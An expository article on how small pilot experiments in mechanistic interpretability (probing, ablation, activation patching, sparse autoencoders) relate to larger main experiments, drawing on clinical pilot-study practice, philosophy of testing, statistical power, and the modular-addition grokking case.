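# Using small pilot experiments to scale up mechanistic interpretability hypotheses

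## How small studies of a model's internals work

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining and altering its internal computation. Developers design the training process, but the network learns its computation from data, so even its developers usually cannot explain how it arrives at a given answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

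Most mechanistic interpretability hypotheses start with one network and a modest set of prompts. A pilot study is a small study that researchers run to decide whether and how to run a larger one, called the main experiment. How much of a pilot's finding holds in the main experiment depends on which tool produced the finding and which aspects of the pilot were small.

### From tokens to a prediction

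Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split varies between models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper presenting a browser tool for teaching interpretability methods to non-experts. The transformer then turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

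Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. It contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, every head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, but not to later ones, then copies in a weighted mix of their contents. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately.

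Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so the vector at any position is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream:

state after layer L = token vector + all attention outputs up to L + all MLP outputs up to L

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this additive form central to the field because it lets researchers divide a prediction into contributions from individual components. The division is approximate because a normalisation step in each layer rescales the sum. A model's activations are the values that flow through it on a particular input, including the residual stream.

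After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 1 to every logit doesn't change them. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a model that has learned where the Colosseum is gives "Rome" a higher logit than "Paris".

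### Four tools on one prompt

To find where in the model the information that makes the answer Rome is, a researcher could start with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from activations. She runs the model on a few hundred landmark names, records the activation at the last token of each name in some middle layer, and trains the probe to separate Italian landmarks from French ones. If the probe then correctly classifies the Colosseum and other landmarks it wasn't trained on, the country can be inferred from that activation.

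A probe can find information in an activation even if the model does not use it. The probe is a separately trained model, and its accuracy does not depend on what later layers do with the activation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists this disconnect among the method's main limitations. The probe may also detect a different property that correlates with the intended one. If the Italian landmarks in the training set are mostly ancient and the French ones mostly modern, a probe that detects age will score nearly as well as one that detects country.

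*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes an experiment in which a probe was tested on a representation that completely lacked the concept it was meant to detect. When the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task, the probe scored about 50%, which is chance, but its accuracy rose as the correlation increased. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise reports linear probes that classify accurately while relying heavily on features that are merely correlated with the concept.

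To find out whether the model uses something, researchers have to change it and watch the output. The crudest method is ablation, in which they set a component's output to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and run the prompt again. If "Rome" is no longer the top answer, the component mattered, but it is hard to tell what it contributed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the activations also carry the facts that the sentence is in English and that it is a statement about a location. Damaging any of this information could make the answer wrong.

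Activation patching is more selective, because it swaps in an activation from a different prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in". ("Corrupted" only means that the key word is different.)
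3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

The two prompts share their language, grammar and kind of question, so whatever the patch changes has to do with the landmark. The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", scaled so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery of the clean run:

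patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Some invented numbers show how it works. Patch A restores most of the clean answer:

| Run | Logit "Paris" | Logit "Rome" | LD | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (Eiffel Tower) | 16 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Corrupted (Colosseum) | 11 | 15 | −4 | 0 |
| Patch A | 14 | 12 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Patch B | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0.5 |

Patch B's score of 0.5 seems good, but the patch only lowered the logit for "Rome" and left the one for "Paris" unchanged. A patch that damages the model at random might do the same, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits as well. They still prefer the logit difference to probability, because components add to logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

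Lincroft and colleagues report a real case with almost the same pair of prompts. They decoded the model's state at the word "Tower" in layer 20 as if it came from the final layer, and the top-ranked token was "France", with "Paris" third. This result is observational, so it has the same limits as a probe. When they copied this one state into the Colosseum run at the same layer, the model's prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris", so the later layers use what the state contains, at least on this pair.

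Patching an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the clean answer, while the reverse patch tests whether it is necessary to keep that answer. These tests can give different results. For example, if two attention heads both carry the city to the final position and either is enough, inserting one restores "Paris", but disrupting one changes little because the other still works. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components made up for about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed, so ablation in such a model makes an important head look minor.

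Patching results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. An older method adds random noise to the landmark's token vectors instead of swapping in another landmark. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI. The effect of patching MLPs had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with swapped landmarks. Across their settings, noise gave peaks two to five times as high. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur in ordinary use. Whatever the reason, researchers could choose different layers for the main experiment depending on which method the pilot used.

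The fourth tool, the feature dictionary, addresses the problem that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a few active features from a large dictionary. For the token at the end of "Colosseum", it might list a dozen features, including one that is active on Italian places. Like the probe, the dictionary only describes the activation. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for something that both predicts a concept and causally affects it, so the researcher still has to suppress the candidate and check whether the probability of "Rome" falls. They warn that even a candidate that passes this test may be only one of several ways the model represents the concept.

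A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour. For the landmark prompt, it might consist of an MLP that adds information about the city at the landmark's last token and an attention head that moves it to the end of the sentence. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by corrupting everything outside it and checking whether the model still gives the right answer.

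### Four ways of being small

A study can be small because it uses few inputs. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for thirteen philosophy graduate students, one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that "steward" ranked highly in the middle layers, though the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably for "copilot". The result is suggestive, but the participant was unsure how to draw "firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior" from it. Testing more prompts, which are easy to run, can show whether the result reflects a stereotype in the model or an accident of that word list.

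Adding more examples does not help if the behaviour is narrow. Testing ten thousand landmarks in the sentence "The X is in" can teach researchers a lot about how a model completes that sentence, but not how it completes "The X was built in", which needs a date. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers looking for the circuit behind a capability define the capability by a dataset of queries, and count the circuit as a success if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. The conclusion therefore applies only to that dataset.

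A small model is easier to analyze, but findings about its parts may not hold for a larger model, which has room for backup components and other ways of doing the task. The small model may also do the task too poorly for there to be much to explain. For example, GPT-2 XL answered only 49.0% of Zhang and Nanda's factual prompts correctly.

A small number of training runs is the easiest limit to overlook, because it seldom appears in a results table. Two networks with the same design and data but different seeds start from different random weights and can end up with different internals. However many prompts it uses, a study of one trained network can establish that a mechanism exists in that network, but not that training tends to produce it. For example, the 145 prompt pairs in GPT-2 XL provide 145 observations of how that network recalls facts, but only one observation of how transformers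 in general do.

### What clinical research means by a pilot

Medical researchers had to insist that a small study is not necessarily a pilot, because the label had become an excuse for small studies. Thabane, Ma and colleagues (2010), in *A tutorial on pilot studies*, list justifications they had heard on an ethics board, including "I have funding for 10 patients only" and "This is just a student project!" Arain, Campbell and colleagues (2010), in *What is a pilot or feasibility study?*, followed up 90 studies from seven medical journals that were labelled "pilot" or "feasibility". Half had announced further work, and 8 led to a main study.

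*Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials* (Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) gives the definitions now in common use. A feasibility study is any study of whether something can be done, whether to go ahead with it and, if so, how. A pilot study is a feasibility study in which the researchers carry out the future study, or part of it, on a smaller scale. The main British funder of health research had kept the two terms separate, and so did the team at first, but 14 of the 15 people who voted at an open meeting preferred an overlap. In the landmark example, checking whether "Colosseum" and "Eiffel Tower" split into the same number of tokens, as a clean swap requires, is a feasibility study. Running the whole patching procedure on 20 pairs before running it on 2,000 is a pilot.

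Pilots also differ in how researchers use their data. After an external pilot, researchers set the data aside and start the main study afresh. An internal pilot is the first stage of the main study, and its data stay in the final analysis. Bond, Lancaster and colleagues (2023), in *Pilot and feasibility studies*, recommend an internal pilot when the only open questions are about things like recruitment and drop-out, and an external pilot when the design is in doubt.

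A British trial of needs assessment for cancer patients uses an internal pilot. Its protocol, *Cancer patients' needs assessment in primary care*, sets a review at 12 months. The trial continues if at least 43 general practices are open, stops if fewer than 27 are, and is reconsidered if the number is in between. The treatment and data collection stay the same whatever the review finds, so the early patients can stay in the analysis. UK BEAM, a back-pain trial that Bond and colleagues discuss, used an external pilot. It revealed a bias in recruitment when whole practices were randomised together, and the team switched to randomising individual patients. Such a redesign would have been difficult after an internal pilot. In another trial, STarT MSK, the team made such extensive changes after an internal pilot that the pilot became external in practice.

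Most of this carries over to experiments on models, including the advice from Thabane and colleagues to plan any pooling of pilot and main data beforehand. Otherwise researchers can look at the pilot result and include it only if they like it. Recruitment has no real counterpart, so researchers instead check things such as whether the model can do the task at all and whether the method detects an effect already known to be there.

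The biggest difference from clinical trials is the cost of data. Patients are expensive, and Teare, Dimairo and colleagues (2014), in *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, note that patients in an external pilot generally do not count towards the final estimate of the treatment's effect, which is a reason to keep such pilots small. Prompts cost almost nothing. A researcher can use 200 of them to choose the layer, the metric and the form of corruption, discard them all, and write 2,000 new ones, so an external pilot is the sensible default. The second set does have to contain new prompts, because running an old one through the same network again returns the same activations. Changing only the landmark in a fixed sentence also adds less evidence than the number of prompts suggests.

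Independent models are scarce because developers usually release only one training run of each large model. If a team can study only six models and sets two aside after a pilot, it has four left. An internal pilot, which keeps the pilot models in the final sample, makes more sense here, provided that the team finalizes its method before it studies the first of the six. It can do so using throwaway prompts in a seventh model that is not part of the sample.

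## Refuting a strong claim and estimating an effect

A pilot on 20 landmark prompts can refute some claims about a model but provides little evidence about others. Suppose a researcher has found an attention head in one model that seems to copy the city from the landmark's name to the end of the sentence. How much more work she has to do depends on what she wants to claim about this "city head".

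### Four kinds of claim

| Kind | Example | What supports it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some model has a head that copies the city | One sound demonstration | Only a search of every model |
| Universal | This model always needs the city head to name the right city | Surviving many tests, though never conclusively | One sound counterexample |
| Comparative | This model relies more on the city head than on the head next to it | Measurements of both heads on the same sample of prompts | A clear difference in the other direction |
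| Magnitude | Ablating the city head removes 60% of the logit difference on average | An estimate with a narrow margin of error, from a sample of a stated population | A margin of error that excludes 60% |

A claim's wording can make it hard to tell whether the claim is universal or about magnitude. "Only the city head copies the city" is universal, because it means that no other component does. "Most models have a city head" is about magnitude, because it means that more than half of models have one, so a single model without the head doesn't refute it.

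"The circuit is complete" may mean that nothing outside the circuit contributes, which is a universal claim and almost certainly false, or that the rest contributes little, which is a claim about magnitude and needs a definition of "little". *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, notes that researchers have no agreed way to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable. It suggests borrowing variance explained from regression, which would make completeness a matter of degree.

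### When one case is enough

A single observation can refute a universal claim, although no number of observations can prove one. The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). Suppose the researcher ablates the city head on 20 prompts and the model still names the right city on 6 of them. The claim that the model always needs the head is then false, and testing more prompts can't change that.

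Popper thought that claims that risk being refuted are also the informative ones. He wrote of the laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say". The claim "the city head is sometimes involved" prohibits almost nothing, so hardly any experiment could count against it.

With existence claims, the asymmetry is reversed. One convincing demonstration proves that city heads exist, but finding none in five models does not prove that there are none, since the sixth may have one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* uses the example of unicorns, which might always be somewhere the observer hasn't looked. Similarly, a researcher who finds no sign that a model plans its rhymes hasn't proved that it doesn't. She can make an existence claim refutable by narrowing it until she can search every place it covers. For example, she can check the claim "One of the 32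 heads in this layer copies the city" head by head.

The number of prompts a pilot needs to refute a universal claim depends on how common the exceptions are. If the model can do without the city head on 30% of prompts, 9 random prompts have a 96% chance of including at least one exception. If it can do without the head on only 1% of prompts, 20 random prompts have an 18% chance of including one, and reaching a 95% chance takes 299 prompts.

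To refute a strong claim, the researcher can choose prompts where she expects it to fail instead of picking them at random. For example, she can try landmarks with the city in their name, like the Berlin Wall. A counterexample is equally good however she found it. But prompts chosen this way are a poor basis for estimating an average, because they provide little evidence of how often the claim fails on ordinary prompts.

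The counterexample does have to be sound. The researcher should define "needs" before she looks at the results, for instance as meaning that the right city is no longer the model's top prediction once the head is ablated. The result should also hold up when someone else repeats the ablation, and preferably when they replace the head's output with its average instead of zero.

Setting numerical bars before the analysis guards against deciding, after six exceptions, that the claim was only ever about obscure landmarks. A claim that misses its bar has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, set such bars and credits them with three of its most useful results, including the discovery that attribution patching, a faster approximation to activation patching, ran opposite to the measured patching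 effects near the end of training.

The same study argues that qualitative claims such as "this MLP feature fires on noun-adjective sequences" are not verifiable in the strict sense. This seems too harsh, since anyone can run such sequences through the model and check whether the feature fires. But researchers do have to specify beforehand how often it must fire on these sequences and how often it may fire on everything else.

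### What 20 prompts can measure

The 6 exceptions in 20 prompts refute the claim that the model always needs the head, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it doesn't. The observed rate is 30%, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 12% to 54%. The interval excludes true rates that would make the pilot's result surprising. At a true rate of 12%, only about 2.5% of 20-prompt pilots would produce 6 or more exceptions, and at 54%, about 2.5% would produce 6 or fewer.

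More prompts narrow the interval slowly:

| Exceptions | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 12% to 54% |
| 60 of 200 | 30% | 24% to 37% |
| 600 of 2,000 | 30% | 28% to 32% |

Every row of the table refutes "always" equally well. Only the bottom row would be much use for judging whether exceptions are more common in this model than in another with a rate of 35%.

These intervals assume that the prompts are drawn randomly and independently from some population. Twenty variations on one sentence don't fully meet that assumption. The researcher also has to specify the population, because the 30% applies only to the kind of prompt she sampled.

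Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, observes that papers usually summarize patching and ablation experiments with a single number, even when the experimenters watched the results come in or steered the evaluation towards suspected failures. He proposes first defining the quantity to be estimated, as the average of a bounded score over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, and then computing an interval for it.

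The method's intervals remain valid even if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops whenever she likes. She can also oversample the awkward cases if she reweights them afterwards, which lets her use the same experiment to look for failures and estimate their frequency. In Asiaee's experiments, the more efficient version of the intervals reduced the resources needed to certify a result by a factor of 10 to 30.

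*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that if researchers skip this step, a single unstable number could give companies and regulators unjustified confidence in a model if they come to use these methods for safety audits.

Finding no exceptions at all is also less informative than it looks. If the model fails on all 20 prompts without the city head, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 14%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. The calculation looks for the rate p at which a run of n prompts without an exception would have a 5% chance:

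(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 20 this gives p = 13.9%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 prompts without an exception, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts.

Clinical researchers face this problem with side effects. In *Pilot Studies*, the US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH) tells its grant applicants that a small pilot in which nobody is harmed does not show that a treatment is safe. Such a pilot would provide much information about safety only in extreme cases, such as a death or repeated serious harm.

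In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) argues that a result supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with the data and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. She calls a test that meets both conditions severe.

Finding no exceptions in a pilot of 20 prompts is consistent with the hypothesis that exceptions make up less than 1% of cases. But the pilot is a very weak test of that hypothesis, because it would still find no exceptions 82% of the time if the true rate were exactly 1%. It is a much stricter test of the claim that the rate is below 14%, since a true rate of 14% would produce the same result only about 5% of the time.

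Mayo also warns against supporting one claim by refuting another. In an example she takes from her opponents, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that claim as strongly as possible. But one swan hardly tests the 90% figure. If 30% of the observed swans were white, the 90% claim would still be favoured over "all swans are black", despite describing the swans badly. In the same way, the six exceptions refute "always needs" without establishing that the model needs the city head 70% of the time.

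Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers disagree with Mayo and favour the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. They accept that this ratio does not depend on how the researchers decided when to stop collecting data, and they hold that the comparison is what matters once the data are in. Mayo replies that researchers who can choose a hypothesis after seeing the data will usually find one that fits well, even when it is false, so how they found it must affect how strongly the fit supports it. Testing the chosen hypothesis on new prompts avoids much of this dispute, because nobody can have fitted it to data that did not exist yet.

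### Why more data can make a test easier

The psychologist Paul Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, noticed that better experiments make tests harder for theories to pass in physics but easier in psychology. A physical theory usually predicts a number. As measurements improve, the range of results that agree with that number shrinks, so a false theory is less likely to pass. A psychological theory usually predicts only that one group will score higher than another. With better measurements, an experiment can detect smaller differences, and Meehl thought there is nearly always some difference to detect.

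He had data to support this. In a sample of more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, he and David Lykken compared 45 miscellaneous variables, including birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of all possible pairs.

Meehl imagined drawing theories from one urn and experiments from another, and pairing them at random. With perfect measurement, every experiment would find a difference, and about half of the differences would be in the direction the paired theory predicted. A worthless theory would therefore pass about half of its tests. He compared this to a meteorological theory that "successfully predicted" rain on 17 April, in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

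Meehl (1990) later described the contrast in terms of the significance test. A significant difference counts against a theory when chemists and physicists compare their data with the number the theory predicts, but in its favour when psychologists compare their data with zero.

Language models resemble psychology as Meehl described it. Every head adds something to the residual stream, so ablating almost any head will change the average logit difference at least slightly. A researcher who predicts only that ablating the city head will lower this difference has a roughly even chance of being right, even if she knows nothing about the head. The same is true if she predicts only which of two heads has the larger effect, since with enough prompts one will nearly always show a larger effect than the other.

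A calculation shows how quickly trivial effects become detectable. Let d be the average change divided by the standard deviation of the change across prompts. When the researcher runs the same prompts with and without the head, the number of prompts she needs is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 7.85 / d²

This gives her 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed to reach that threshold 80% of the time. An effect with d = 0.05 is tiny, because the standard deviation of the change across prompts is twenty times its mean. Yet 3,140 prompts are enough to detect it, and that many are easy to get.

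Suppose she instead predicts that ablating the city head will remove 70% to 90% of the logit difference, and the true average is 60%, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across prompts. With 20 prompts, her margin of error is about 18 points, so a sample average of 60% would be compatible with a true average anywhere from 42% to 78% and would not refute her prediction. With 500 prompts, the margin is about 3.5 points, and the same sample average would refute it. When she predicts a range, more data make a wrong prediction more likely to be refuted, as they do for Meehl's physicist.

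In the blog post *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) agrees with Meehl's diagnosis but doubts that psychologists should try to imitate physics. He considers precise theories of human behaviour gross oversimplifications that nobody expects to fit. He would rather build the best model available and use it until the data show how to improve it.

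A commenter on the post objected that directional predictions are not always weak, and this seems right. Getting the direction right is informative when there is a serious reason to expect the opposite result. For example, finding that removing the city head lowers the logit difference would be informative if researchers had good grounds to think that the head suppresses the right answer.

Interpretability researchers can make more precise predictions than psychologists because they can record every activation and rerun the same network as often as they like. But a pilot will rarely justify a very narrow range. A prediction of "at least half of the logit difference" is modest, but it still excludes the trivial effects that would satisfy "more than zero".

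### Planning the main experiment from a pilot's effect

If a researcher uses the effect measured in a pilot to choose the size of the main experiment, that experiment may be too small. Suppose the pilot estimate for the city head is d = 0.8. The formula then gives 12.3 prompts, so she runs 13. If the true effect is 0.4, she needed 50, and with 13 she has only about 30% power. She will probably find nothing significant and may conclude that the pilot was a fluke, although the effect is real.

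An error of this size is common. With 20 prompts and an observed d of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.3. By the formula, the main experiment would need nearly 90 prompts at the lower limit and 5 at the upper limit.

Kraemer, Mintz and colleagues (2006), in *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations*, warned clinical researchers that planning trials in this way will most likely lead them to abandon studies worth doing and to make the studies they do carry out too small. They said there were many excellent reasons to run a pilot, and objected only to using it for power calculations.

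A simulation by Westlund and Stuart shows how often a pilot's effect leads to the wrong decision. Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, reproduces the results. The rule was to go on to a main trial if the pilot's estimate exceeded 0.25, the smallest effect assumed to be worth having. For each true effect, they simulated 100,000 pilots:

| True effect | Pilots that favour a main trial | Correct decision |
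|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | Stop |
| 0.2 | 43% | Stop |
| 0.5 | 81% | Go on |
| 0.8 | 97% | Go on |

The rule works well when the effect is large. But when there is no effect, nearly one pilot in five favours a main trial, and when the effect is twice the threshold, about the same share would end the project. Standard theory gives similar percentages for about 50 patients split between two groups, or about 12 prompts in a paired comparison. Many interpretability pilots could easily be larger than that. Stuart explained in a comment on a blog post by Gelman (2018) that the paper grew out of seeing too many grant panels read too much into effect sizes from tiny pilots.

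Reporting an interval helps only if the researcher also has a sensible rule for using it. Sim simulated 20 pilots of 34 patients each, in which the true effect was 10 points and the smallest important effect was 4. Eleven pilots supported a main trial if the whole interval had to lie above 4, but all 20 did if the interval only had to include some value of at least 4. Oddly, a smaller pilot can be more likely to pass the looser rule, because its interval is wider and so more likely to reach 4.

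Sim advises separating the effect researchers expect to find from the effect worth finding. The second is a matter of judgement, and no pilot can measure it. In an experiment on a model, the second is the smallest effect of interest, and it should determine the size of the main experiment.

Random error alone would make pilots overestimate an effect about as often as they underestimate it, but selection makes overestimates more common. An observed effect is the true effect plus an error, so a researcher who continues only after observing a large effect will tend to continue when the error is positive. NCCIH gives the same warning about very large pilot effects, which may show that the true effect is not zero but are likely to overstate its size.

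In the example with 13 prompts, an effect is significant only if the observed d is above about 0.54. The true d is 0.4, so every significant result in the right direction is an overestimate, and these results average about 0.72. If several teams ran this experiment and published only the significant results, readers would think the effect was almost twice its real size.

Searching through components makes overestimation worse. Suppose a researcher measures 100 heads on 20 prompts each, none of the heads has any effect, and their errors are independent. The highest d among them will still be about 0.56 on average, by chance. If she reports that head and its score, she will be reporting an effect that doesn't exist. *High-Dimensional Statistics* suggests that statisticians could help by developing methods for testing many hypotheses at once, since researchers may screen thousands of neurons.

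A simpler safeguard is to choose the head on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. The choice doesn't inflate the second estimate, because any luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the new prompts. In the example above, the second estimate would be near zero. The researcher can still use the first set to learn how much the effect varies between prompts, which she needs for planning. Sim thinks this use of pilot data is less dangerous, partly because researchers can revise their estimate of the variation as the main data come in.

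### When the instrument may be at fault

The main objection to relying on refutation is that a failed prediction never counts against the theory alone. To predict what happens when she ablates the city head, the researcher must assume that the ablation removed the right thing, that it did not damage the rest of the model, and that her measure can detect the change. If the prediction fails, any of these assumptions could be false instead of the theory. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis.

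Popper admitted that a theory can always be saved this way, but he called an excuse ad hoc if it led to no new prediction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Uranus, which strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied. Astronomers kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet. This was fair because they could use the proposal to predict where the planet would be, and they found Neptune there in 1846.

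One could make this kind of excuse for the six prompts on which the model managed without the city head. Perhaps a backup head took over, as Heimersheim and Nanda's discussion of backup components would suggest. That proposal is reasonable because it predicts that the model will fail on those six prompts if both heads are ablated. Saying only that the model must have compensated somehow doesn't help, because that would fit any result.

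Even if the backup head is found, only some versions of the claim could still be true. The model did not need the city head on those six prompts, so "always needs" remains false. "The city head always copies the city" may still be true, because the head could copy the city on every prompt even if another head can also do so.

Meehl was less patient with excuses than Popper was. He described researchers who blame a failed prediction on an assumption, test that assumption in a new experiment that relies on other doubtful assumptions, and continue like this for years. Their work has neither refuted nor supported any part of the theory, though it looks like an integrated research programme to an uncritical reader.

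A positive control limits this freedom by testing the method on a case where the answer is already known. Before the researcher looks for the city head in a new model, she could apply the same ablation to a component known to matter for the task and check that the effect appears. If it doesn't, she should fix the method before drawing any conclusion about the city head. Once the control works, she can no longer explain a null result by saying that the code never changed the model.

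*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of mechanistic claims about how models explain themselves, shows why the strength of the control matters. It tested a small edit to the internals of three language models, which rarely changed the text they wrote. In one set of runs, the effect on the text was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 measurements for Qwen3-1.7B, 2,975 of 2,988 for Qwen3-8B and 1,987 of 2,010 for Llama-3.2-3B. The study had used a deliberately large edit to confirm that the intervention worked at all.

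The small edit did not change the models' text, but the study attributes this to the coarseness of the measure rather than to the edit having no effect. The models always wrote the token with the highest score, so an edit could change the scores without changing the text. On the Colosseum prompt, for example, an edit that cut the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" from 4 logits to 1 would not change the answer. The large edit showed that the measure could detect a large effect, but not that it could detect a small one.

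A useful positive control needs an effect about as weak as the weakest one the researcher cares about, and it should resemble the case under study. A method that reliably finds where a model stores the location of the Colosseum may still miss a plan for the end of a sentence, which might be spread over more components or appear at a different position. If nobody has found a hidden process in any model, there may be no natural control for it. Researchers can train a model to carry out the process and test the method on that model, but the trained version may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

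The control is also a small sample, so if the method detects a known effect in 10 cases out of 10, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, by the same calculation as for the prompts without exceptions. A sceptic can also ask how anyone knows that the known component matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each new check is open to the same sort of doubt, so checking can never settle the matter completely. In practice, researchers have to stop at a control that both supporters and critics of the claim accept, and the two sides will agree on one much more easily before they have seen the result.

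A method can pass a positive control and still report effects that aren't there, since a method that reports an effect everywhere would pass every time. Catching this error requires cases where there should be no effect, such as ablating a random head or making an edit of the same size in an irrelevant direction. If removing the city head lowers the logit difference by 2, and removing a random head from the same layer typically lowers it by 1.8, the researcher has learned more about how fragile the layer is than about the city head. In *What Would Falsify It?*, the few text changes caused by control edits were identical for both types of control, so they did not depend on the direction of the edit.

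## Modular addition and whether every network learns the same algorithm

One sound counterexample is enough to refute the claim that all networks trained on a task learn the same algorithm. Researchers have often tested this claim on modular addition, where you add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. The task is small enough that researchers can run a network on every possible input.

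### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. It memorized those within about 1,400 passes through the training data, but took roughly 10,000 passes to get the remaining pairs right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

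The trained network treats numbers as angles:

1. It turns each input into a point on a circle. The number a becomes (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. It adds the two angles, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
3. It scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.
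4. It does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. At the lowest frequency, each number is 51.4° further round the circle than the one before, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The scores are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
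| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, 2 ranks first, but it leads 1 and 3 by only 0.38. Adding the second frequency increases the lead to 1.60.

The extra frequencies matter more when p is 113. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel.

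Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing or replacing parts of the network and recording the loss, a measure of prediction error. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with fitted wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the logits except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
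| Keep only the 10 directions in the MLP's activations that carry the five frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those 10 directions | 5.27 |

Removing what would be noise under the account improved the network's performance, while removing what would be essential made it worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

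Nanda and colleagues then applied similar ablations to copies of the network saved during training. The network gradually came to rely on the five frequencies between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. The loss fell suddenly afterwards, as training removed the memorized answers. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier copies. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when grokking would happen.

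### What stayed the same across training runs

Four more networks with the same design but different seeds also added angles. Each used three or four frequencies instead of five, and the frequencies differed between seeds. Nanda and colleagues then analyzed 27 networks with other amounts of training data, other values of p, a second layer or a different method of discouraging memorization. They concluded that every network that generalized after training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, used some version of the algorithm. The cosine formula explained 64% to 99% of the variance in the 27 networks' logits.

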